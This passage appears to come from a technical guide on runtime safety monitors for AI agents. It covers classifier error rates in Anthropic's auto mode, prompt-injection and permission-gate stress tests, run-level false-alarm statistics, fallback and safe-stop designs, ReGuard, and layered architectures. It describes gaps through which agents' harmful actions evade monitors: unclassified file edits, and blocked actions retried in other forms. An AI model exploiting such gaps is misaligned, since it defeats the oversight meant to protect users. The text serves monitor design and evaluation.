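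The 17% is also a rough figure, based on about nine of 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample is missing harmful actions that nobody noticed.

### Rare harm and long runs

If harmful actions are rare, most alarms will be false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose again that one call in 10,000 is harmful. In a million calls, the classifier blocks 83 of the 100 harmful ones. It also blocks 0.4% of the 999,900 harmless ones, or about 4,000. Only 83 of the 4,083 alarms, about 2%, are real.

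These alarms are still worthwhile by the cost rule. Each real alarm saves $8,000 and comes with about 48 false ones, which cost about $240 in total at $5 each. The 2% matters more if people have to review the alarms, because Anthropic's study of human approval found that people catch fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on.

The share of alarms that are real depends as much on how often harm occurs as on the monitor. With the same error rates, 17% of alarms would be real if one call in 1,000 were harmful, and 68% if one in 100 were. A developer who tests a monitor on a test set where half the cases are harmful will see a much higher share of real alarms than the monitor's users will.

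False alarms also accumulate over a run. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless calls is

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33%

Over 500 calls, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. To keep that chance at 5% for a run of 100 calls, the rate per call would have to be about 0.05%, an eighth of auto mode's. Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent may retry a blocked action in several forms. Fewer runs may therefore have a false alarm than this formula predicts, but those that do may have several.

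Data on whole sessions are scarcer. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a block. The article treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But even if no action was harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce blocks in about 10% of sessions with only 26 classified calls each. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many blocks were justified.

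Misses accumulate too if an agent keeps trying. With a 17% chance of a miss on each independent attempt, a harmful action gets through within three attempts 43% of the time. Auto mode also hands control to a person after three blocks in a row, so the agent can't raise that chance further by retrying immediately.

### Later results and an independent stress test

In August 2026, Anthropic published more favourable figures, some of which came from outside its experiment with paid testers. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across both groups combined, the miss rate fell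 from 12% to 7%.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence that the monitor works, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without auto mode. There is better evidence that a monitor can help an agent that is easier to attack. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation, and the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

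An independent test from April 2026 had produced much worse figures. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many requests were vague, and permitted targets sat next to forbidden ones with similar names. The researchers had fixed in advance which targets each request covered. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

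Part of the problem was that some actions never reached the classifier. Auto mode allows edits to files in the project folder without classifying them, and in this test some of those files controlled the jobs and services. A command to cancel another user's job went to the classifier, but if the agent deleted the job's entry from a file, nothing checked the edit. Such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions. Among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

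These rates are compatible with Anthropic's 17% because they were measured on different actions. Ji and colleagues built their tasks around whether the user's request covers a particular target, the judgment Anthropic had found hardest for the classifier. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of tool calls, so it often can't check who owns a job. Their environments were artificial, they tested only one model, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

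Still, the result is worse than the miss rate alone suggests. Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the unsafe actions and 19.8% of the safe ones, so a block did not indicate whether an action was unsafe. For requests that involved production systems, it blocked more of both kinds, 25.3% of the unsafe actions and 34.8% of the safe ones, which looks like a lower threshold rather than better judgment. Of all the blocks in this test, 55% were correct, compared with 2% in the example of ordinary traffic, because 56% of the test's actions were unsafe. Blocking at random would have been correct about as often.

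### Limiting false alarms over a whole run

A monitor that checks every step against a fixed threshold has more chances to raise a false alarm the longer the run lasts. A *betting statistic* instead limits the probability of a false alarm over the entire run, even when the run's length isn't known in advance.

The monitor starts with evidence of 1, like a gambler with one dollar, and bets that the run needs intervention. At each step, a simple detector either gives a warning (*X* = 1) or doesn't (*X* = 0). In the version that Chen and colleagues use in *Learn then Bet*, the evidence *E* changes as follows:

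*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × exp(λ*X*ₜ)/(1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(λ))

Here *p*₀ is the highest warning rate the designer considers normal, and λ sets the size of the bets. Suppose *p*₀ is 25% and exp(λ) is 5. A warning then multiplies the evidence by 2.5, and a step without one halves it. If a healthy run gives warnings on 25% of steps, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1, so the gambler makes no profit on average.

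By Ville's inequality, the probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α in a healthy run is at most α. To limit false alarms to 10% of healthy runs, the monitor acts when the evidence reaches 10:

| Step | Warning? | Evidence |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Yes | 2.50 |
| 2 | No | 1.25 |
| 3 | Yes | 3.13 |
| 4 | Yes | 7.81 |
| 5 | Yes | 19.53 (act) |

A monitor that acted on the first warning would interrupt 99.7% of healthy runs within 20 steps. The guarantee requires that the chance of a warning at each step of a healthy run is at most 25%, whatever happened earlier in the run. If one failed command tends to trigger a series of warnings, the actual rate of false alarms can exceed the guaranteed limit.

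Unlike CUSUM, this statistic has no reset, so good behaviour early in a run delays detection later. At the start of a run, three warnings in a row are enough to raise an alarm. After ten quiet steps, the evidence has fallen to about 0.001, and an alarm takes eleven warnings in a row.

Many monitors produce a score between 0 and 1 at each step instead of a warning. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) converts such scores into evidence by estimating how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. The 1/α rule would apply directly to the exact ratio, but the ratio has to be estimated from past runs, and a version of the rule that used estimated ratios exceeded its false-alarm limit on some datasets.

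E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from data. It records the highest evidence reached at any step of each successful past run, then chooses a level that few of those runs exceeded. To be 95% confident that at most 5% of successful runs will trigger an alarm, it needs at least 59 successful past runs, or 299 for a 1% limit. The method can limit misses instead by swapping the roles of successful and failed runs, but it then needs the same number of recorded failures, and few developers have 299 records of seriously harmful runs.

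On one set of research questions, Sadhuka and colleagues set the false-alarm limit at 40%. A rule that acted whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 flagged 60% of the successful runs and 84% of the failed ones. E-valuator flagged 31% of the successful runs and 78% of the failed ones. Adjusting the raw scores to be accurate probabilities did not reliably keep false alarms within the limit, because even when the score is accurate at every step, it may fall below the threshold at some point in a successful run.

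### LeBet on coding tasks

LeBet, a system Chen and colleagues presented in November 2026, also learns what should count as a warning. They tested it with Ministral 3 8B, a small language model, on the 300 programming tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using 180 runs for training and 120 for evaluation. A search through combinations of 5,356 candidate conditions produced seven rules, which involve repeated failed actions, tool errors, and editing and testing activity. A step counts as a warning if any rule applies.

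Warnings were common even in successful runs. From step 50 on, the share of steps with a warning stayed at or below 68% in 31 of the 34 successful training runs, and at or above 88% in 59 of the 146 failed ones. LeBet set *p*₀ halfway between, at 78%, and required the evidence to reach 100 before stopping a run. At these settings, each warning multiplies the evidence by only about 1.07, so LeBet can't stop a run before step 73, even if every step produces a warning. That delay may be acceptable when the goal is to save computation, but it would be far too long for an agent that can delete a database in one call.

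In the evaluation, LeBet stopped 29 of the 98 runs that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, a false-positive rate of 13.64%. It saved 34.46% of the tokens. The number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19, but precision, the share of finished runs that solved their task, rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. Precision rose only because LeBet stopped a larger share of the failing runs than of the successful ones. Tokens used per solved task fell by about 24%, which helps a developer who can use the saved tokens on other tasks.

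LeBet's parameter α was 1%, far below the measured false-positive rate. α covers only the risk that a normal run produces strong evidence by chance. The training procedure also allowed up to 10% of successful runs to exceed the expected rate of warnings, and the learned rules may fit new runs less well than the training runs. With 22 successful runs in the evaluation, the true false-positive rate could be from about 5% to 33%.

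Of the 32 runs that LeBet stopped, 91% would have failed, but stopping runs at random would have been right 82% of the time, because 82% of all the runs failed. Failure is also a poor guide to harm, because an agent may complete its task by stealing a password, and a detector trained on repeated errors would probably miss the theft.

### How to judge a monitor

Error rates per action measure how well a monitor classifies individual calls, but users experience whole runs. A developer should also report how many harmless runs had at least one false alarm and how many harmful runs caused harm despite the monitor. Both numbers depend on run length, so a rate from 12-step tests is weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on an agent that works overnight. The developer should also state how common harm was in the test and recalculate the share of alarms that are real, using the frequency of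 harm expected in use.

An alarm must also come in time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures the *early intervention rate*, the share of detected harmful runs in which the first alarm comes between the first harmful step and three steps later. It tests several monitors on 108 harmful and 108 harmless coding runs, including one that looks for 847 text patterns and a language model that judges each step.

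| | Text patterns | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful runs detected | 86.1% | 95.4% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 77.8% | 5.6% |
| Early intervention rate | 23% | 89% |
| Real alarms if 8.1% of runs are harmful | 9% | 60% |

The pattern monitor detected most harmful runs, but ordinary code triggered its first alarm, on average five steps before the harmful action. An alarm at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 24%. If 0.1% of runs were harmful instead of 8.1%, the share of the language model's alarms that were real would fall from 60% to about 2%.

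The early intervention rate needs adjusting for other uses. It doesn't count an alarm raised before the first harmful step, which suits a monitor that detects violations but penalises one that correctly predicts them. The three-step allowance is too long for irreversible actions, because a secret is already public one step after the agent publishes it. For these actions, only an alarm raised before the action executes should count. When an agent approaches harm slowly, the developer should compare the time of the alarm with the time of the last recoverable state, where that state can be calculated.

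Counting completed tasks shows whether a monitor achieves safety by preventing work. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, each run with and without the monitor, to count the runs it rescues and the runs it ruins. A small pilot can be imprecise when either kind of run is rare. On their household tasks, the agent succeeded about 11% of the time, so one pass through 50 tasks would contain only five or six successes that the monitor could ruin. In their tests on research questions, all the ruined runs came from interventions at the very start, when the agent was about to answer correctly. A developer who records the step at which each intervention occurs can find and fix a pattern like this.

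Finally, the test should include kinds of run that were not used to build the monitor. Felicia and colleagues based their 216 test runs on types of incident they had kept out of development, though language models wrote the runs and real agents may behave less neatly. LeBet's evaluation used new tasks, but Chen and colleagues split a single benchmark at random. Their guarantee assumes that future runs resemble past ones, and a new model, tool or group of users can break that assumption. A developer can imitate such a change by leaving one tool or type of task out of the training data and measuring the error rates on it separately.

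## Choosing what happens when the monitor fires

Even a timely alarm prevents harm only if the monitor's response can take effect in the time left. The response also determines how much a false alarm disrupts the agent's work. For ProbGuard's household agents, for example, warnings reduced task completion far less than halts did.

### Five responses and the time they need

A monitor can refuse the action, ask the agent to reconsider, substitute another action, hand over to a person or halt the run.

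| Response | Works if | Does harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | Nothing gets worse while the agent looks for another way | Inaction is dangerous |
| Ask the agent to reconsider | There is time for another reply, and the agent heeds the warning | The agent carries on, or abandons a sound plan |
| Substitute an action | A known action leads to safety from the present state | The monitor has wrong information about the state |
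| Hand over to a person | Someone is available and can act in time | The danger develops faster than the person can respond |
| Halt the run | The surroundings stay safe without the agent | Other processes continue, or a task is half done |

A refusal takes effect at once, so it suits actions that would do all their damage in one step. The agent may still try to get the same result another way.

Asking the agent to reconsider takes at least one more reply from the model. A few seconds rarely matter in a coding task, but a car moving at ten metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds. Asking also relies on the agent that caused the problem to correct it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives the agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The agent has to request the rollback itself, so the tool is little use when the agent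 is heading for harm but has no sign that its plan is failing.

A substitute action can be worse than none if the monitor receives false data. Hobbs and colleagues cite the F-16's collision avoidance system, which must not respond to a failed navigation sensor by rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it into the ground. The system therefore checks its inputs and does not intervene if a part it relies on has failed.

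In the incident over Arizona, the system acted only after warnings to the student pilot had failed. A cockpit voice called out the altitude, and the instructor radioed three times, at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, but the student was unconscious. An agent's user may likewise be asleep when a request for approval arrives, so the monitor needs a default action for when nobody answers. It can refuse a proposed payment by default, but if an account is already running down, it has to cut spending.

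If the margin allows, a monitor can also try a mild response before a stronger one. In the subscription account, an agent with $4,200 and a daily outflow of $500 can safely leave its subscriptions unchanged for one day but not two. The monitor can therefore prompt the agent once to cancel a subscription before having to cancel any itself.

### Simplex and the limits of the fallback

Control engineers have long paired a capable but unproven controller with a simple, reliable one. Crenshaw (2008) describes a 2001 paper in which the computer scientist Lui Sha presented *Simplex*, an architecture that switches between the two.

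*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove the same of a faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing items and checks that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does.

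A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is right. The monitor therefore checks whether the command would leave the system in a state the simple controller can handle. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

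In a Simplex system, a state is therefore recoverable only if the actual fallback can keep the system safe from there. The viability kernel is the largest set of recoverable states that any fallback could achieve, and a weaker fallback has a smaller set. The monitor also has to allow for movement between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by the furthest the system could move in one time step and switches to the fallback when the state leaves the smaller set.

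The subscription account shows how much the fallback matters. The table gives the lowest balance at which each fallback can still keep the account from falling below its $2,000 floor if $500 leaves the account each day.

| Fallback | Lowest recoverable balance |
|---|---:|
| Cut the outflow by $100 a day, starting at once | $3,500 |
| Wait three days for a person, then make the same cuts | $5,000 |
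| Halt the agent and leave the subscriptions running | None |

Waiting for a person adds three charges of $500, so the monitor has to step in while the account still holds $1,500 more. Halting the agent can't keep any balance above the floor. Even an account with $50,000 would fall below it on day 97. A designer can therefore give the agent more freedom by improving the fallback instead of the forecast.

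The designers of the F-16's automatic recovery system had to time recoveries to suit the pilots as well as the manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted. Their requirements ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. This order helped pilots accept the system. One pilot had warned that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn it off.

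Sha lists three conditions for this kind of arrangement. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, the simple part must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers have planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so the protection is lost if an operating-system fault crashes the safety controller. For a language-model agent, this is a reason to run the monitor and fallback on a separate system that the agent cannot change.

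Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) show in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during the run can replace an advance proof that the fallback is safe. The monitor tests each recovery plan as it arrives and stores the latest one that passes. If the next plan fails, the monitor carries out the stored one. In one of their case studies, neural networks that sometimes produced unsafe commands still prevented collisions in groups of F-16s. In the subscription account, a language model could propose which services to cancel first, and simple arithmetic could check the plan. The method only works when someone can predict what a plan will do.

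The designer also has to decide when the agent gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *unlatched* systems, which return control as soon as the state is safe, from *latched* ones, which wait for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. Returning control automatically is reasonable after an ordinary mistake. But if an outsider has tampered with the agent's instructions, the agent will probably repeat the dangerous action, so the monitor should wait for a person to approve.

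### Stopping software safely

A stationary car is usually safe, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe fallbacks that end in a circling pattern for aircraft or a safe orbit for spacecraft. A software agent in the middle of a task may also have no safe place to stop.

A designer can make some tasks safer to stop by changing the order of the steps. Suppose an agent moves a customer to another flight by cancelling the old seat and then buying a new one. If the monitor halts the agent between the two steps, the customer has no seat. If the agent buys the new seat first, the same halt leaves the customer with two seats, which costs money but is easier to fix.

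*POLAR* (2026) uses a definition from classical planning, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Cancelling the seat is not reversible in this sense if another passenger can take it. POLAR works out a recovery sequence before the action runs, so a person can inspect the sequence before approving the action.

A *transaction* groups steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) applies this to AI agents. The agent makes reversible changes in a shadow copy, while outward actions wait in an outbox until the system has validated them. If the monitor stops the run before then, no outsider has received anything. But if the agent needs an airline's reply before it can take the next step, the request cannot wait in the outbox.

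For such tasks, POLAR describes systems that use the *saga* pattern from databases. Each step has a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, and after a failure the system runs these actions in reverse order. Compensation does not always fully undo a step. An agent can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have acted on the first message.

Checkpoints let a system return to an earlier point in the run. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together. If the system restored only the files, the agent's context would still record changes that no longer existed. *ACRFence* (2026) points out that a checkpoint cannot undo actions already performed on outside services. It surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensured each tool call takes effect exactly once, so an agent that resumes from a checkpoint may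 send the same payment again.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats a retry as safe only if there is evidence that the first call did not run, the service recognises duplicates, or repeating the call has no further effect. Otherwise, the system has to find out from the service what happened.

A safe stop can combine these methods:

1. The monitor blocks new calls from the agent and any helper agents.
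2. It rolls back transactions that have not taken effect and completes those that are past the point of reversal.
3. It asks outside services about calls that never returned a result.
4. It deals with anything that would continue without the agent, such as scheduled jobs, rented servers and subscriptions.
5. It saves the conversation, the environment and a list of unresolved effects for the person who takes over.

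The monitor has to allow time for all of this. If a rollback takes five minutes, it must begin at least five minutes before the harm can no longer be prevented.

### How ReGuard learns when and how to intervene

A designer can calculate a fallback for a bank account, but for most tasks someone has to write one by hand or train one. Pandya and colleagues train the monitor and the fallback together. Their system, ReGuard, is a version of Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, a very small language model. It reads a text description of the agent's surroundings and estimates the *safety value*

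*V*(*z*) = max over π of min over *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ)

Here *z* is the model's internal summary of the observations so far, π is a policy for choosing actions, and ℓ(*s*ₜ) is the margin at time *t*. Each policy has a worst margin over the whole run, and *V* is the highest of these. If *V* is negative, no policy can avoid harm. *V* is the value that the kernel calculation found by working backward, without the opponent.

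ReGuard learns by trial and error in a simulator. It estimates *Q*(*z*, *a*), the safety value after taking action *a*, from the equation

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − γ)ℓ(*s*′) + γ min { ℓ(*s*′), max over *a*′ of *Q*(*z*′, *a*′) }

where *s*′ and *z*′ are the state and summary after the action. In this equation γ is a discount factor, set to 0.99, and has nothing to do with the γ in the barrier condition.

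Suppose an action would leave a car 5 metres from the nearest obstacle, but the best possible continuation has a value of −1. Then *Q* = 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.94. The negative value marks the action as dangerous, even though it would leave the car with 5 metres of clearance. Training repeatedly adjusts *Q* to fit this equation. With γ at 0.99, each exact update shrinks the error by at least 1%, so repeated updates approach a single solution, which they might not do without the discount.

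During a run, ReGuard works as a switch:

1. The agent proposes an action *a*.
2. If *Q*(*z*, *a*) is positive, ReGuard lets the action through.
3. Otherwise, it replaces the action with the one that has the highest *Q*.

The driving tests also require the car to reach a goal, since a car that circles forever would be safe but useless. Pandya and colleagues therefore add a margin *g* that is positive at the goal and train ReGuard with

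*Q*(*z*, *a*) = (1 − γ) min { *g*(*s*′), ℓ(*s*′) } + γ min { ℓ(*s*′), max { *g*(*s*′), max over *a*′ of *Q*(*z*′, *a*′) } }

A positive value now means that the car can reach the goal without crashing. The discount can only raise the value in the first equation, so a state where failure is narrowly unavoidable may look safe. In the second equation it can only lower the value, so any error it introduces is on the cautious side.

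### Driving with ReGuard

The simulated car moves at a constant speed past two obstacles. Every half second, the driver chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive alone, so this test measures the quality of the recovery policies, not how well they protect another agent.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same method, exact knowledge of the world | 85.2% | 13.2% |
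| One-step method, trained on the driver above | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step method, trained on a language model's judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came within eight percentage points of the driver with exact knowledge. The one-step methods learned from a rating of each action, not from the result of a whole run. They did well when the ratings came from the best driver, but a designer who had that driver would not need to train another. With ratings from a language model, which are easier to obtain, their success rate fell to 44.4%.

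In another experiment, Pandya and colleagues used ReGuard and several alternatives to protect three Llama models that were driving a simulated car. One alternative was a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. When it detected danger, it ended the simulation, whereas a real car would have kept moving. It had the lowest failure rate of all the systems because a run that ends before the crash does not count as a failure. But such a run does not reach the goal either, so the success rate was no higher than without a monitor.

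The researchers then gave the LlamaGuard monitor a recovery policy, but success hardly improved, mainly because the policy got control too late. One of the two policies they tried was the one-step driver, which had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs on its own, so the policy itself was not the main problem. The car's turning radius is 12 metres, so if it is heading straight for the edge of the road, it needs about 12 metres to turn away. It travels 5 metres per decision, so a monitor that looks one decision ahead detects the danger only when the edge is within 5 metres. Between 12 and 5 metres from the edge, the car can no longer turn away in time, but the monitor raises no alarm.

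ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models, although the researchers had trained it with only the smallest. They attribute this to training the monitor and the recovery policy together. They did not test a long-range monitor with a separately trained recovery policy, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from joint training and how much from looking further ahead.

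### A shopping cart and a reluctant driver

In the shopping test, the agent must bring a cart below $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, while the unmodified Llama models succeeded with four or five.

One cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent had to leave two that together cost less than $50. Only 4 of the 21 possible pairs met this condition. An unprotected Llama model removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. After the third removal, the two cheapest items left were $34.00 and $16.99, which add up to $50.99. The agent still had two removals to make, but it could no longer meet the budget and finished at $118.98. A monitor that looked only at the cart's total would not have flagged the third removal, because it lowered the total.

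This example illustrates a doomed state well but is weak evidence for ReGuard. Eight carts are too few to compare systems that differ by two or three successes. And because removing the most expensive item each time always gives the lowest possible total, one line of code would have done at least as well as ReGuard, which trained for 150 hours on this task. A fallback is worth training only when nobody can write a good one by hand.

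In the last experiment, ReGuard played a passenger advising a driver, who was played by another language model. The prompt gave ReGuard the right move, so the test measured whether it could persuade the driver. When ReGuard advised at every step, the success rate was 84.9%, compared with 82.4% for the same small model before training. When the driver listened only to urgent advice, the rate was 53.3% with ReGuard and 42.9% with the model before training.

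When ReGuard gave advice only if it classified the driver's intended move as dangerous, the ordinary driver's success rate rose from 44.9% without advice to 64.2%, and the reluctant driver's rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. Some of this gain must come from the supplied answers, which the driver did not have when acting alone. ReGuard also intervened in 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the reluctant one, for whom it used more urgent wording. A real driver would probably stop listening to a passenger who gave warnings that often.

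### ReGuard's overconfidence and other limits

ReGuard's most important weakness is that it detected only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback would fail. It made few needless interventions, flagging only 1% of the actions from which the best recovery policy could still have kept the car safe. Its boundary is therefore roughly right for the best recovery policy, but its own fallback is less capable than that policy.

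This breaks the Simplex principle that the recoverable set must match the actual fallback. A designer could set the intervention threshold for *Q* somewhat above zero, though this would cause more false alarms. If a simulator is available during the run, the monitor could also test the real fallback from each proposed next state and rely on *Q* only when it can't run that test.

Training ReGuard requires a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm. Simulating a car or a shopping cart is much easier than simulating a company's network or the people who receive an agent's emails. Each definition of harm also needs its own training run, and Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee of safety. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and a stronger model might recover much better without special training, as GPT-4o's result in the shopping test suggests.

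### Does an agent need three layers?

Different rules can work together, each with its own response. Fixed permissions can block some calls outright, a plan check can return the plan for changes, and a trajectory rule can take over during the run if the margin gets too small.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that safety requires three layers, in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. They describe a robot that visits residents in a care home:

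- **The user layer** checks the plan against the user's intentions, permissions and ethical rules before the robot acts. It rejects a route through a bathroom with the cameras on.
- **The operational layer** checks whether the present surroundings are ones in which the robot may work. It blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way.
- **The functional layer** corrects movements as they happen. It holds the robot back when a resident enters the corridor.

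Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes, and lower layers report problems to those above. For example, if furniture blocks a room, the functional layer reports it and the user layer can revise the plan. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) had already combined such guarantees with Simplex switching, so the proposal's newer part is the claim that three layers are the minimum.

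The argument for this minimum is that information becomes available at three different times. The robot's instructions are available before it starts, the condition of the rooms is known only when its sensors observe them, and its exact movements are known only while it moves. Bensalem and colleagues require a separate check as each kind of information arrives. They prove that any design with fewer than three stages either violates one of these requirements or "implicitly reconstruct[s]" the three stages inside one component.

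The proof supports checking at different times, because no review of a plan can establish that a corridor will be empty ten minutes later. But it does not show that an agent needs three separate monitors. A single program that made all three checks would count as a hidden version of the three layers, so no working design could be a counterexample. The paper's reason for making the layers explicit is still sensible, since engineers can then test each one separately.

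The number three also comes from how the paper divides up safety. Each tool result gives a software agent new information, so a finer division would produce many more stages. In the subscription account, one calculation of *h* covers both the present state and the effect of the next action, so separate operational and functional layers would add little.

The requirement to settle the user's intentions before any observation fits software poorly. When a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent has to look at the branches before anyone can judge which ones the request covers. Bensalem and colleagues justify the requirement on the grounds that physical actions can't be undone, but an agent working in Cordon's shadow copy can act first and be checked before its changes take effect.

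Their numerical example, with invented probabilities, also contains errors. The three layers succeed with probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92%. If nothing is known about how their failures overlap, the chance that all three succeed is at least

0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

The paper gives a second lower bound of 83.0%, which is higher than the 82.6% it calls exact. The formula for this second bound omits the case in which all three layers fail together, so it gives an upper bound. Another calculation that the paper calls exact gives 85.7%, because its inputs are inconsistent with the others. Only the 77% figure is safe to rely on.

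The effect of adding layers depends on whether they guard against the same danger. In the care home, each layer handles a danger that the others do not, so the system can be no safer than its weakest layer. When two checks guard against the same danger, one can catch what the other misses. If one misses 17% of harmful actions, the other misses 10%, and their errors are independent, only 1.7% get past both. Bensalem and colleagues warn that layers built on the same language model may fail together, so a fixed permission rule may complement a classifier better than a second classifier would.

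The designer also has to decide which layer takes precedence when two conflict. Bensalem and colleagues apply the tightest limit and forbid whatever any layer forbids. This is safe when doing nothing is safe, but it can disable the fallback. For example, a rule against changing subscriptions without the user's consent also blocks the cuts that would keep the account above $2,000. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that handles the most critical danger first, even if avoiding the ground means briefly entering forbidden airspace. Before a software agent's run begins, the designer should check the fallback's actions against every ban and get the user's consent for any exceptions.
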